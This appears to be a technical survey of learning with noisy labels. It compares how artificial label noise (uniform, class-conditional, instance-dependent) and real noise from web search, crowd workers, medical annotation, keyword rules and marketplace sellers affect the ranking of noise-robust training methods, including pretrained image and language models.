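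Tuning on clean labels uses information that a user with only noisy labels lacks. It can also hide how much a method depends on the kind of noise, because each kind gets its own best settings. PENCIL's original experiments used different settings for different kinds of noise on CIFAR-10. Ortego and colleagues did not reach reasonable accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the settings PENCIL suggests for that dataset, and the same settings did poorly on WebVision.

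Comparing methods under a single configuration can also mislead. According to *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), most comparisons use the same, seemingly arbitrary learning rate for every method, so we can't know whether the losing methods would have done better with a proper search. For one of its own comparisons, the paper selected settings on 40% uniform noise. Reusing such settings under other kinds of noise favors methods whose best settings stay the same.

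In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023), most methods scored higher when using clean validation labels both for tuning and for deciding when to stop training. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) offers an alternative to clean labels, with theorems showing that a small noisy validation set is reliable for choosing between models.

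For uniform noise this is easy to check. A classifier with true accuracy a has an expected accuracy on noisy labels of

r/(K − 1) + (1 − rK/(K − 1)) · a,

which rises with a, so the better classifier also scores higher on the noisy labels, apart from chance. With non-uniform noise, a classifier that shares the annotators' confusions gains an advantage, which was also a risk in Gu and colleagues' tuning. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) gives an example from CIFAR-10 images with human labels. A classifier with self-supervised pretraining scored 46.5% on the noisy validation labels and one trained with co-teaching scored 45.9%, but on clean labels they scored 65.8% and 69.9%. The gap on the noisy labels is small enough to be chance, but a user relying on it would still have chosen the worse model.

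### Later studies of the same two factors

In 2020, Sachdeva and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what asymmetric open-set noise would be, and left semantic noise to future work. Benchmarks since then have mostly varied one factor. Zhao and colleagues, for example, treat 20 CIFAR-100 classes as outside the label set and add either uniform or asymmetric errors to the rest, so only the closed-set noise varies.

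Feng and colleagues come closest to repeating the comparison. They took known and outside classes from the same dataset so that the two would not differ in picture style. They then gave each outside class either a random known label or the label of its most similar known class. In their experiments, both versions reduced accuracy less than closed-set noise did.

They also proved that which version is worse depends on whether the network memorises the labels. If it learns the noisy-label probabilities without memorising, random labels do no more harm than similar-class ones. Random labels add the same amount to the probability of every known class and leave the classes' order unchanged, while similar-class labels add everything to one class and can change the predicted class of a borderline image. If the network memorises each label, similar-class labels do no more harm than random ones.

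Their results for networks trained from scratch agree with the second case. With 40% open-set noise on a benchmark made from CIFAR-100, cross-entropy scored 71.4% with random labels and 82.9% with similar-class labels. That is a much larger gap than in Ortego and colleagues' results, possibly because ordinary training does nothing to limit memorisation. Methods built for noisy labels responded differently to the two versions:

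| Method | Random labels, 20% | Similar-class labels, 20% | Random labels, 40% | Similar-class labels, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 88.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| EvidentialMix | 88.4 | 89.8 | 82.7 | 87.2 |
| DSOS | 84.6 | 85.4 | 76.5 | 83.2 |
| DivideMix | 78.3 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 67.5 |

SSR selects examples by their features, and DSOS is designed for outside images. DivideMix is the only one of the four that does worse with similar-class labels at both rates, and at 40% it scores 15 points below cross-entropy. Similar-class noise can thus be the mildest kind for ordinary training but the most harmful for a method that repairs labels. Feng and colleagues add that the choice of settings may partly explain the differences between methods.

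*AEON* (Garg, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) made both kinds of noise depend on the individual image. Its benchmark first replaces some CIFAR-100 images with outside scenes and then mislabels some of the remaining images. At 40% for each step, only 36% of the training set is still correctly labelled. The paper's method estimates the two noise rates during training. It uses the loss to find closed-set errors and an energy score, which reflects the network's total evidence for the known classes, to find outside images. It reached about 47% accuracy on this benchmark, while competing methods stayed below 38%. With random noise at the same nominal rates, its lead was only about three points. Making the noise depend on the image therefore widened the gap between methods, but the closed-set and open-set noise changed together, so it is unclear which was responsible.

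## Does any artificial noise predict how methods do on real noisy data?

No artificial noise predicts how methods rank on every kind of real data, because real label errors differ by source. Web searches mostly add images that belong to none of the classes, while human annotators mostly confuse the classes with each other. Uniform noise, the usual test, exaggerates both the harm from web noise and the gains methods make on it. On medical labels, methods that did well under artificial noise often did worse than ordinary training.

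### What real label errors consist of

WebVision, the web-search collection on which Ortego and colleagues tested DRPL, has no verified training labels, so Albert drew three random samples of 2,000 images from its first 50 classes and sorted them by hand. On average, 70.3% of the images had the right label, 24.4% belonged to none of the 50 classes, and 5.3% belonged to another of the 50. About four in five errors were open-set. This share depends on the list of classes, since some images that belong to none of the 50 classes would belong to a class in a list of 1,000.

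Clothing1M, by contrast, has mostly closed-set errors, because all its pictures came from a clothes database. It holds about a million clothing photographs in 14 classes, and an estimated 38% of its labels are wrong.

For human errors, the main source is CIFAR-N, the relabelled version of CIFAR that *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* introduced. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each CIFAR-10 training image. The dataset has several versions:

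- Using one worker's label per image gives a noise rate of 17% to 18%.
- A majority vote lowers it to 9.0%.
- The "worst" version uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one, which raises the rate to 40.2%.

All three workers gave the same label to 60.3% of the images and the correct label to 59.8%, so they agreed on a wrong label for only about 0.5%, or roughly 240 images.

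The workers often confused trucks with automobiles and animals with other animals, and their other errors were few and roughly uniform. On CIFAR-100, where one worker labelled each image, 40.2% of the labels are wrong, and most classes have fewer than four common wrong labels. Some of the errors are debatable. For pictures of a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

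The errors also depend on the individual image. The paper divided each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar images and compared how often each wrong label occurred across the groups. The frequencies differed between groups far more than they would under class-conditional noise with the same transition matrix (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶).

### Web noise at ten controlled levels

A dataset like WebVision has one fixed noise rate, so it can't be used to measure how a method's performance changes as noise increases. To vary the noise, Jiang and colleagues started with two clean datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 varied classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). They collected 212,588 web images for these classes, mostly by searching for the class names, and workers made about 800,000 yes-or-no judgements on whether the images matched their labels. They then replaced between 0% and 80% of the clean images in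 each class with web images whose labels the workers had rejected, such as flies labelled "ladybug". They also made versions with uniform noise at the same ten levels.

Ordinary training worked much better under web noise than under uniform noise. Networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet reached a peak accuracy of 64.5% at 40% web noise and 56.9% at 40% uniform noise. At 80% noise, the figures were 48.8% and 25.9%. *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Jiang and Yang, 2020) singles out the most extreme case, Stanford Cars at 60% noise, where accuracy was 66% under web noise and 9% under uniform noise.

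One possible explanation is that the wrong web images are easy to ignore because they differ in style from the original clean images. Jiang and colleagues tested this by building a version in which every training image came from the web. Accuracy still varied less than half as much across noise levels as it did under uniform noise.

They also proposed MentorMix, which Gu and colleagues later tested on their raters' labels. For each small batch of examples, it does the following:

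1. Compute each example's loss, and give the example a weight of 1 if the loss is below a moving threshold and 0 otherwise.
2. Draw a partner for each example from the same batch. Examples with a weight of 1 are about 2.7 times as likely to become partners as those with a weight of 0.
3. Blend the pair as in mixup. An example with a weight of 1 gets the larger share of its own blend, and an example with a weight of 0 gets the smaller share.
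4. Optionally, weight the blends again by their own loss, which helps most at high noise rates.

If an image of a cat labelled "truck" has a high loss, it might contribute 30% of a blend with a correctly labelled image of a dog. The target is then 0.3 "truck" and 0.7 "dog", so the wrong label has less influence but doesn't disappear.

At 50% noise on Mini-ImageNet, MentorMix beat ordinary training by 16.3 points under uniform noise but by only 2.4 points under web noise. Jiang and colleagues conclude that web noise is less harmful but harder for current methods to overcome. One likely reason is that many of the web images, like other open-set noise, have no correct label for a method to recover.

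### How the scoring affects the ranking

These comparisons use peak accuracy, but a user who has only noisy data can't tell when the peak occurs. The paper also lists final accuracies, which come from the runs with the best peaks. The next table averages both measures over the ten noise levels for networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet.

| Method | Uniform, peak | Uniform, final | Web, peak | Web, final |
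|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.3 | 49.7 | 64.9 | 57.3 |
| Dropout | 59.3 | 46.5 | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| Bootstrapping | 60.1 | 49.3 | 65.5 | 57.4 |
| Mixup | 60.7 | 55.5 | 66.0 | 61.9 |
| MentorNet | 61.8 | 59.1 | 65.1 | 60.4 |
| MentorMix | 70.9 | 69.2 | 67.0 | 65.8 |

Dropout is a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. On web noise it ranks third by peak accuracy and last by final accuracy. At the 40% noise level, its peak accuracy is slightly higher than MentorMix's (66.1% against 66.0%), but its final accuracy is almost 12 points lower (53.0% against 64.7%).

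Peak accuracy favours methods that do little to prevent memorisation, because it is recorded before memorisation lowers their accuracy. It therefore understates the gains on web noise for someone who trains to the end. On web noise, MentorMix beats ordinary training by an average of 2.1 points in peak accuracy and 8.5 in final accuracy. Its gains under uniform noise are larger, at 12.6 and 19.5 points.

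How well uniform noise predicts the ranking on web noise also depends on whether methods are scored by peak or final accuracy. By peak accuracy, MentorNet falls from second under uniform noise to fifth under web noise. By final accuracy, the two rankings are almost the same, except that mixup and MentorNet swap ranks and bootstrapping and ordinary training are nearly tied.

On Stanford Cars, the best method differs between uniform and web noise, whichever score is used. MentorMix has the highest average peak accuracy under uniform noise (67.7%, compared with 64.2% for mixup and 62.8% for dropout), but dropout leads under web noise, with 84.1% compared with 83.6% for MentorMix. That lead is only half a point, and dropout and MentorMix each win at five of the ten noise levels. Dropout also trained for 100 extra epochs because it learns more slowly, which may have helped it.

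Jiang and colleagues tuned each method separately at every noise level, and judged each setting on the same clean images that they used to report the results. They tried nine combinations of settings for MentorMix, five for dropout and four for mixup. A method with more attempts is more likely to score high by luck, and the comparison shows only what each method can reach under favourable conditions.

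### Do networks still learn clean patterns first?

Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy fell from its peak by a considerably smaller share under web noise than under uniform noise. On Mini-ImageNet at 40% noise, ordinary training lost 24% of its peak accuracy by the end of training under uniform noise and 15% under web noise. They suggest that networks may not learn clean patterns first when the noise comes from the web, and warn that stopping training early may not help much.

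The fall from the peak shows only how much late training harms the network, not what the network learned first. A network could learn the clean patterns first and then memorise the web images with little harm, because a fly labelled "ladybug" conflicts less with real ladybugs than a truck with that label would. Ortego and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why images from outside the known classes have a mild effect when they resemble one of those classes.

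The warning about early stopping applies better to Stanford Cars than to Mini-ImageNet. On Mini-ImageNet with web noise, ordinary training finished 7.6 points below its peak on average, so stopping at the right time would have helped. On Stanford Cars, networks trained from scratch lost almost nothing after their peak under web noise, but they also lost little under uniform noise, so we can't learn much from those runs about how the two kinds of noise differ.

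### Human labels against random flips with the same matrix

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* compares human labels with artificial ones more closely by pairing each version of CIFAR-N with class-conditional noise that has exactly the same transition matrix, so the two differ only in which images are mislabeled. The paper reports each method's accuracy on the human labels and the gap between the two kinds of noise, which add up to the accuracy under random flips. The table uses the "worst" labels for CIFAR-10, and both datasets have a noise rate of about 40%. Co-teaching+ is a version of co-teaching in which the networks learn only from examples they disagree on, and CAL is designed for instance-dependent noise.

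| Method | CIFAR-10, human | CIFAR-10, random flips | CIFAR-100, human | CIFAR-100, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.7 | 86.7 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Forward correction | 79.8 | 86.9 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3 | 85.9 | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| CAL | 85.4 | 85.8 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| DivideMix | 92.6 | 92.9 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the differences between methods disappear under the random flips. Only DivideMix clearly beats ordinary training, and CAL and co-teaching+ do slightly worse than ordinary training. On the human labels, CAL gains 7.7 points and co-teaching+ gains 5.6. Methods therefore gain more on these real labels than on the artificial ones, the reverse of the result for web noise. The artificial noise also differs, since the web experiments used uniform noise and the CIFAR-10 experiment used flips that follow the human confusions.

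Human errors also differ from a single labelling model's errors. On labels from a model with a 38% error rate, none of the methods that Lee and colleagues tried got above 65% accuracy, whereas DivideMix reaches 92.6% on human labels with a similar noise rate. The networks differ, but the gap is probably also due to the workers rarely making the same mistake, which leaves correct labels on similar pictures.

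With 100 classes, random flips are a good guide to how methods do on human labels. The paper reports results for eight methods on CIFAR-100 with both kinds of noise, and the three best methods are the same, in the same order. Ordinary training is last in both.

### Finding the wrong labels in real data

Many methods depend on detecting wrong labels, so their success on real data is limited by how easy the errors are to detect. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, tested detection on its own. Each detector ranks the training examples by how suspicious their labels look and flags the most suspicious ones, in a share equal to the noise rate. Its score is the percentage of wrong labels it misses.

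The table compares four detectors. The first uses the loss in the last epoch, as small-loss selection does. The second averages the network's probabilities over all epochs and computes the loss from the average. The third counts the epochs in which the network's prediction differed from the label, as IDO does. The fourth, which the paper proposes, uses the averaged probabilities to compare the given label with the most probable other label. Food-101N is a collection of food photographs with real label errors.

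| Detector | CIFAR-10, uniform, 20% | CIFAR-10, flips to one class, 20% | CIFAR-10N, 9% | CIFAR-10N, 40% | Clothing1M, 38% | Food-101N, 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-epoch loss | 9.0 | 13.3 | 33.9 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Loss from averaged probabilities | 7.6 | 8.1 | 25.2 | 15.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Count of wrong predictions | 7.6 | 5.6 | 23.8 | 12.8 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
| Label against strongest rival | 7.2 | 6.1 | 23.4 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |

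Every detector misses more errors on real labels than on artificial ones. The datasets also differ in their images and noise rates, so the fairest comparison is between versions of CIFAR-10. The detector that compares the label with its strongest competing class misses 5.7% of the errors at 50% uniform noise, but 12.6% with human labels at a 40% noise rate. On Clothing1M, one class has 1,185 wrong labels and 149 correct ones, and most detectors did no better than chance in that class. The theory predicts this when the wrong labels in a class outnumber the right ones and agree with each other.

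Pickler and colleagues find that real noise often behaves like flips to a single class, because people tend to confuse a picture's class with only a few others. Comparing the label with the strongest competing class helps most in that case. Under flips on CIFAR-100, this comparison missed 17.7% of the errors, while the loss from the averaged probabilities missed 41.4%. The comparison also did better on CIFAR-10N and Clothing1M, though by only two to three points, and did worse on Food-101N. The paper on IDO reports smaller gains on real datasets, which is consistent with errors there being harder to detect.

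### Medical labels

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* has the clearest example of artificial noise failing to predict real results. Its artificial tests on tissue images include uniform noise and instance-dependent noise, in which a trained model's predictions determine which wrong label an image gets. But the chance that an image gets a wrong label is drawn at random and doesn't depend on how hard the image is. Oyen and colleagues found that noise in which only the choice of wrong label depends on the input had about the same effect as class-conditional noise.

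At 20% noise, most methods did well. At 90% noise, no method scored above 30%, even at its peak. The 90% results are a poor test of the methods, because the tissue images have nine classes, and uniform noise above 88.9% makes the true label less common than each wrong label.

The benchmark also tested methods on three datasets with real label errors. DRTiD has photographs of the retina labelled by community health workers, with expert consensus taken as correct. Kaggle DR+ also has retina photographs, and CheXpert has chest X-rays whose labels a program extracted from written reports. The table gives final accuracy. CDR limits how much it updates the parameters that mostly fit noise, and DISC, like DivideMix, reuses suspect images with new labels.

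| Method | Tissue images, instance-dependent, 50% | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.5 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 37.1 |
| SCE | 56.2 | 56.0 | 65.9 | 40.5 |
| CDR | 59.1 | 50.8 | 67.9 | 38.0 |
| Co-teaching | 86.5 | 38.3 | 62.4 | 35.3 |
| DivideMix | 82.4 | 41.1 | 54.0 | 21.2 |
| DISC | 82.1 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 31.4 |

Co-teaching, DivideMix and DISC gain 26 to 30 points on the tissue images but do worse than ordinary training on all three real datasets. SCE and CDR barely help on the tissue images but beat ordinary training on all three real datasets. Ordinary training has the highest peak accuracy of all the existing methods on both retina datasets.

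The kind of noise is probably not the only cause. In the real datasets, some diagnoses are much rarer than others, and selection methods tend to discard correctly labelled images of rare classes. On a set of skin images with 20% artificial noise, co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image in two rare classes and scored zero on both. But when the benchmark made the tissue images just as unbalanced, co-teaching still beat ordinary training overall, though not on the rare classes.

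A modified DISC beat ordinary training on all three real datasets, and its final accuracy on DRTiD rose from 45.2% to 57.2%. The modifications were separate selection thresholds for common and rare classes, smoother labels early in training and an extra robust loss. They were made together, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the treatment of rare classes.

### Choosing artificial noise for a real source

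Albert shows that an artificial benchmark can help when its mix of errors matches the mix in real data. The paper's method, DSOS, averages each example's label with the network's prediction. If the two agree, the average is concentrated on one class. If the network confidently prefers another class, the average has two equal peaks, which suggests a closed-set error. If the network has no preference, the average peaks at the label and the rest is spread thinly across the classes, which suggests an outside image. DSOS relabels closed-set errors and pushes the targets of outside images towards equal probability for every class.

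DSOS, developed on CIFAR-100 with a mixture of outside images and uniform errors, also did well on real web noise. On Jiang and colleagues' Mini-ImageNet with 50% web noise, it reached 66.1%, compared with 63.3% for MentorMix and 60.9% for ordinary training. The mixture predicted the other methods' results less well. Early-learning regularisation (ELR), which holds a network to its early predictions, scored 2.8 points below mixup on the mixture with 20% of each kind of noise but 0.8 points above mixup on WebVision.

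Which method does better also depends on the source of the errors. With two networks combined, DSOS beat DivideMix on WebVision by 78.8% to 77.3%, while DivideMix beat DSOS on Clothing1M by 74.8% to 74.1%. Relabelling is more useful on Clothing1M, where more of the mislabelled pictures belong to one of the dataset's classes.

The best available match for each source, judging by these experiments, is as follows:

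| Real source | Closest artificial noise | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Outside images that resemble the class, with a few closed-set errors | It reproduces the size of the effects better than the order of the methods |
| Human labels, 100 classes | Class-conditional noise with the measured matrix | The order of the middle-ranked methods |
| Human labels, ten classes | Labels from a pool of varied models | Still only 6% to 13% closer to human labels than uniform noise, in Gu and colleagues' measurements |
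| Clothes database | Flips between similar classes | Classes in which most labels are wrong |
| Medical labels | None of those tested | The methods that gain most under artificial noise fall below ordinary training |

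## Do pretrained models make the type of noise matter less?

Pretraining removes most of the harm from uniform noise if the pretrained features suit the task. It helps less with errors that depend on the input, such as when people confuse similar categories. Pretraining can therefore widen the gap in harm between these two kinds of noise, though the evidence for this comes mainly from text.

Most of the image networks discussed so far started from random weights. A pretrained network has already been trained on other data. Fine-tuning continues to train the whole network on the new, noisy labels. Linear probing freezes the network, uses it to turn each input into a list of numbers (its features), and trains a linear classifier on those features.

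### What pretraining can replace

Uniform noise below its limit affects only the part of the error bound that depends on V/n, where V measures the richness of the classifier and n is the number of training examples. Pretraining can make that part small. For a linear classifier on pretrained features, V is roughly the number of features times the number of classes. With 512 features and ten classes, V is about 5,000, a tenth of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the classifier can't memorise the labels one by one.

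This protection weakens when there are few examples. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) trains linear classifiers on 5,000 CIFAR images with up to 1,280 features each. V then exceeds the number of images, so the bound guarantees little. The paper tests only uniform noise.

In the worst case, pretraining does not reduce the other part, ε, the share of inputs without a usable signal. In practice, it may help if the pretrained features place mislabelled cats among correctly labelled ones.

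### Uniform and web noise after fine-tuning

Jiang and colleagues ran their web-noise benchmark twice, once with a network trained from scratch and once with a network pretrained on ImageNet. Each cell below gives peak accuracy under uniform noise, then under web noise, both averaged over ten noise levels.

| Method | Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | Stanford Cars, from scratch | Stanford Cars, fine-tuned |
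|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.3 / 64.9 | 82.3 / 81.6 | 53.8 / 77.7 | 70.0 / 82.4 |
| Mixup | 60.7 / 66.0 | 81.7 / 82.4 | 64.2 / 82.5 | 73.1 / 85.0 |
| MentorNet | 61.8 / 65.1 | 82.9 / 82.4 | 56.8 / 78.9 | 75.9 / 82.6 |
| MentorMix | 70.9 / 67.0 | 84.2 / 83.3 | 67.7 / 83.6 | 78.2 / 86.9 |

On Mini-ImageNet, the two kinds of noise have nearly the same effect when a pretrained network is fine-tuned. Fine-tuning also reduces MentorMix's gain over ordinary training under uniform noise from 12.6 points to 1.9. But the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet are ImageNet classes, so the pretrained network had already learned them from clean labels.

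Stanford Cars is the fairer test, and pretraining only halves the gap between uniform and web noise there, from 24 points to 12. The ranking of methods also still changes with the type of noise. MentorNet is second of eight methods under uniform noise, almost six points above ordinary training, but sixth under web noise, where it gains 0.2 points. In the paper that introduced IDO, DivideMix also used a pretrained network when it fell in the ranking under flips between similar classes.

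Jiang and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a network pretrained on clean data as a simple way to deal with noisy labels, and better pretrained networks are likely to give better results. Across seven network designs, accuracy on ImageNet correlated strongly with accuracy after fine-tuning on web noise (a correlation of 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars). They found no such correlation for networks trained from scratch.

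Gu and colleagues made a similar comparison with labels from their pool of raters. On CIFAR-10 and on cats versus dogs, three network designs pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate than the same designs trained from scratch, and their accuracy fell more slowly as the raters' error rate rose. So pretraining also helps against semantic noise from a pool of raters. These tests did not include uniform noise, so they can't show whether pretraining helps more against semantic or uniform noise.

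### A linear classifier that ignores the noise

Zhu and colleagues proposed linear probing as a remedy for memorisation. Their classifier is a logistic regression with no correction for the noise, and they chose its settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels. The best features came from DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled images.

The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-N, next to two of the strongest methods on its public leaderboard.

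| Method | CIFAR-10N, majority vote (9% wrong) | CIFAR-10N, worst labels (40%) | CIFAR-100N (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 95.0 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| ProMix | 97.7 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| Linear, DINOv2 features | 98.7 | 95.7 | 83.2 |
| Linear, ImageNet features | 89.2 | 85.3 | 62.9 |
| Linear, features from unlabelled CIFAR images | 91.8 | 87.8 | 58.0 |
| Linear, raw pixels | 40.7 | 38.4 | 16.6 |

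With DINOv2 features, the linear classifier scored highest on five of the six sets of human labels, and ProMix scored slightly higher on the sixth, the worst labels. The result depends heavily on DINOv2, because the same recipe with features learned only from CIFAR images scores below DivideMix on all three label sets in the table. Zhu and colleagues say that overall accuracy depends on feature quality.

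Noise-handling methods add little on top of such features. Zhu and colleagues compared cross-entropy with two robust losses, ELR and one other technique on DINOv2 features. All five scored between 95.5% and 96.7% on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, and cross-entropy was the best on CIFAR-100N. When networks were trained from scratch on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, DivideMix beat ordinary training by 15 points.

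### Does the result hold for other kinds of noise?

Zhu and colleagues also added artificial noise to CIFAR-10. They tested uniform noise and an instance-dependent kind from earlier work that flips labels at random, with chances that depend on the image. These are the accuracies with DINOv2 features:

| Noise rate | Uniform | Instance-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| 20% | 99.2 | 98.9 |
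| 30% | 99.1 | 98.2 |
| 40% | 99.1 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 99.1 | 74.7 |

Uniform noise barely reduces accuracy until its rate approaches the theoretical limit. Accuracy is 95.5% at 80% noise and falls to 10% at 90%. Instance-dependent noise is harmless up to 30% but lowers accuracy by 25 points at 50%, probably because a wrong label is by then the most probable one for many images. At 40% noise, accuracy with the worst human labels is 95.7%, which is between the accuracies for the other two kinds. An experiment on raw features would have hidden this contrast. A linear classifier on pixels has 41% accuracy without noise and loses only four points at 60% uniform noise.

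The experiments include no labels from a single trained model and no images from outside the classes, so they don't show whether the recipe works on the hardest semantic noise or on open-set noise. The closest test of open-set noise with a pretrained network is Jiang and colleagues' web noise, since many of its wrong images belong to none of the classes. Web noise did no more harm than uniform noise on Mini-ImageNet and much less on Stanford Cars. However, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network rather than using frozen features.

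### Fine-tuning brings memorisation back

Linear probing and fine-tuning give very different results on noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from a small version of DINOv2, then fine-tuned the whole network from that point:

| Training labels | Linear classifier only | Then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 96.1 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote (9% wrong) | 94.8 | 93.3 |
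| CIFAR-10N, one worker (17%) | 94.4 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels (40%) | 91.1 | 67.4 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 83.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100N (40%) | 72.5 | 64.8 |

Fine-tuning helps when the labels are clean but hurts once 9% of them are wrong. On the worst labels, it lowers accuracy by 24 points. A pretrained network can still memorise wrong labels when its weights can change, and it then loses the protection that the simple classifier gave. Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuned scores look much better partly because they are peak accuracies.

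### Features that do not fit the task

Gu and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet did not improve accuracy on their lymph node scans when the labels came from raters. They attribute this to how little the scans resemble ImageNet photographs.

Classifiers trained on frozen features can also do badly under uniform noise. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trained a linear classifier on DINOv2 features of ISIC2019, a set of skin-lesion photographs. The classifier scored 62.2 with clean labels, 47.2 with 20% uniform noise and 40.9 with 40%. It scored 48.1 with 40% asymmetric noise, so uniform noise was worse here.

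One possible reason is class imbalance. The classifier gives rare classes extra weight, and uniform flips move many images from common classes into rare ones, where they may outnumber the correctly labeled images. The features also separate the diagnoses poorly, which leaves less margin for error than on CIFAR-10.

Selecting examples by their loss failed on these features, so the paper selects them by agreement instead:

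1. Train the linear classifier on all examples.
2. Keep the examples whose label matches its prediction.
3. Train a small neural network on those, and use it to filter the examples again.
4. Train the final network on what remains.

At 40% uniform noise, this raises the score from 40.9 to 51.9, still ten points below the linear classifier on clean labels. The first filter keeps about 6,900 of the 17,732 images, although about 10,600 have correct labels, so it discards at least a third of the correctly labeled images.

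### BERT on random errors and on keyword rules

BERT is a language model that Google pretrained on a large body of text, and researchers often fine-tune it to classify texts. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) compared random label errors with errors made by automatic labelling rules. They added random errors to English news articles (AG-News, four topics) and film reviews. The rule-based errors came from news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, two West African languages, labelled using keyword lists. A list of African countries and capitals, for instance, identifies texts about Africa.

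They stopped training when accuracy on a noisy validation set peaked, and also trained a copy to the end. Test accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Noise | Clean labels | Noisy labels, stopped early | Noisy labels, trained to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | Uniform, 40% | 94.4 | 92.4 | 84.5 |
| AG-News | Uniform, 70% | 94.4 | 85.5 | 43.8 |
| Yorùbá | Keyword rules, 33% | 74.5 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
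| Hausa | Keyword rules, 50% | 83.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

With early stopping, BERT loses nine points under 70% uniform noise but 37 points under 50% noise from keyword rules. Early stopping gains 42 points under the uniform noise and nothing under the rule-based noise, which suggests that BERT learned the rules' mistakes as early as their correct labels. Consistent with this, a threshold on the loss separated random wrong labels from correct ones well, but was much less accurate on the rules' labels.

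Some of the gap may come from dataset size rather than the noise, since AG-News has 108,000 training articles and Hausa has about 2,000 headlines. The Hausa noise is also past the tipping point for at least one class, since most of the headlines the rules label "Nigeria" are about something else.

Loss correction didn't help on Hausa even with the true transition matrix, scoring 46.6%. The same correction raised accuracy from 88.9% to 92.9% on AG-News with 45% of labels flipped to a single wrong class. If the labeling rules' errors on Hausa depended only on the true class, the correction should have recovered some of the lost accuracy, though 2,000 examples may be too few to show it. Co-teaching, given the true noise rate, scored 31.7% on Hausa, 15 points below ordinary training.

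### Sellers who list products in the wrong category

*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab et al., 2024) avoids the problem of size with 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. Sellers had listed 15% of the products in the wrong category, and the correct categories came from customers' complaints or the company's experts. The researchers fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model of the same family as BERT, on the sellers' labels and on labels with artificial noise at the same rate.

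The class-conditional flips in the table follow the confusions of a classifier trained on the same data. GJSD is a noise-robust loss, and self-paced learning drops the examples with the highest loss in each batch.

| Method | Clean labels | Uniform | Class-conditional flips | Sellers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 72.0 | 70.8 | 63.7 |
| GJSD | 74.6 | 73.3 | 70.6 | 63.6 |
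| ELR | 74.8 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 63.7 |
| Co-teaching | 74.9 | 72.4 | 70.6 | 63.3 |
| Self-paced learning | 74.9 | 72.6 | 65.6 | 59.1 |

The sellers' errors reduce performance by 11 points, nearly four times as much as uniform noise does. GJSD is best under uniform noise and ELR is best under class-conditional flips, but no method does noticeably better than ordinary training on the sellers' errors. Self-paced learning gains 0.6 points under uniform noise but loses 4.6 on the sellers' labels.

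Rączkowska and colleagues also measured how often the model predicted the same wrong label for held-out product titles that were mislabeled. The share was near zero under uniform noise, between 2% and 8% under flips between similar categories, and 70% with sellers' real errors. Since 15% of the products have a wrong label, repeating 70% of those errors would lower accuracy by about 10.5 points if the model would otherwise have got them right. The measured loss is 11.1 points.

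Sellers' errors concentrate in certain categories. They often list safety shoes as ankle boots or derby shoes, so the training data contain few correctly labelled safety shoes and many mislabelled ones. In many categories more than half the labels are wrong, which rarely happens under the artificial noise.

The dataset may exaggerate the effect because its correctly labelled titles come from the most popular products, while its mislabelled ones come from complaints and clean-ups. If the two groups differ in other ways, a model can learn to mislabel the less popular kind of product, since it sees few correctly labelled examples of that kind.

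### A larger language model

Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, tested whether a much larger model gives different results. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only two small matrices per layer, whose product is added to those weights. Their instance-dependent noise is semantic because it comes from the mistakes of an LSTM, a small and older type of text network, which they trained themselves. They picked texts at random from those the LSTM misclassified and labeled them with its answers.

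These are the accuracies of Llama without any noise handling, at 40% noise:

| Dataset | Classes | Clean labels | Uniform | Flips to one class | LSTM's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 97.0 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 63.2 |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | 5 | 58.1 | 49.6 | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 88.1 | 72.8 | 63.8 | 70.1 |
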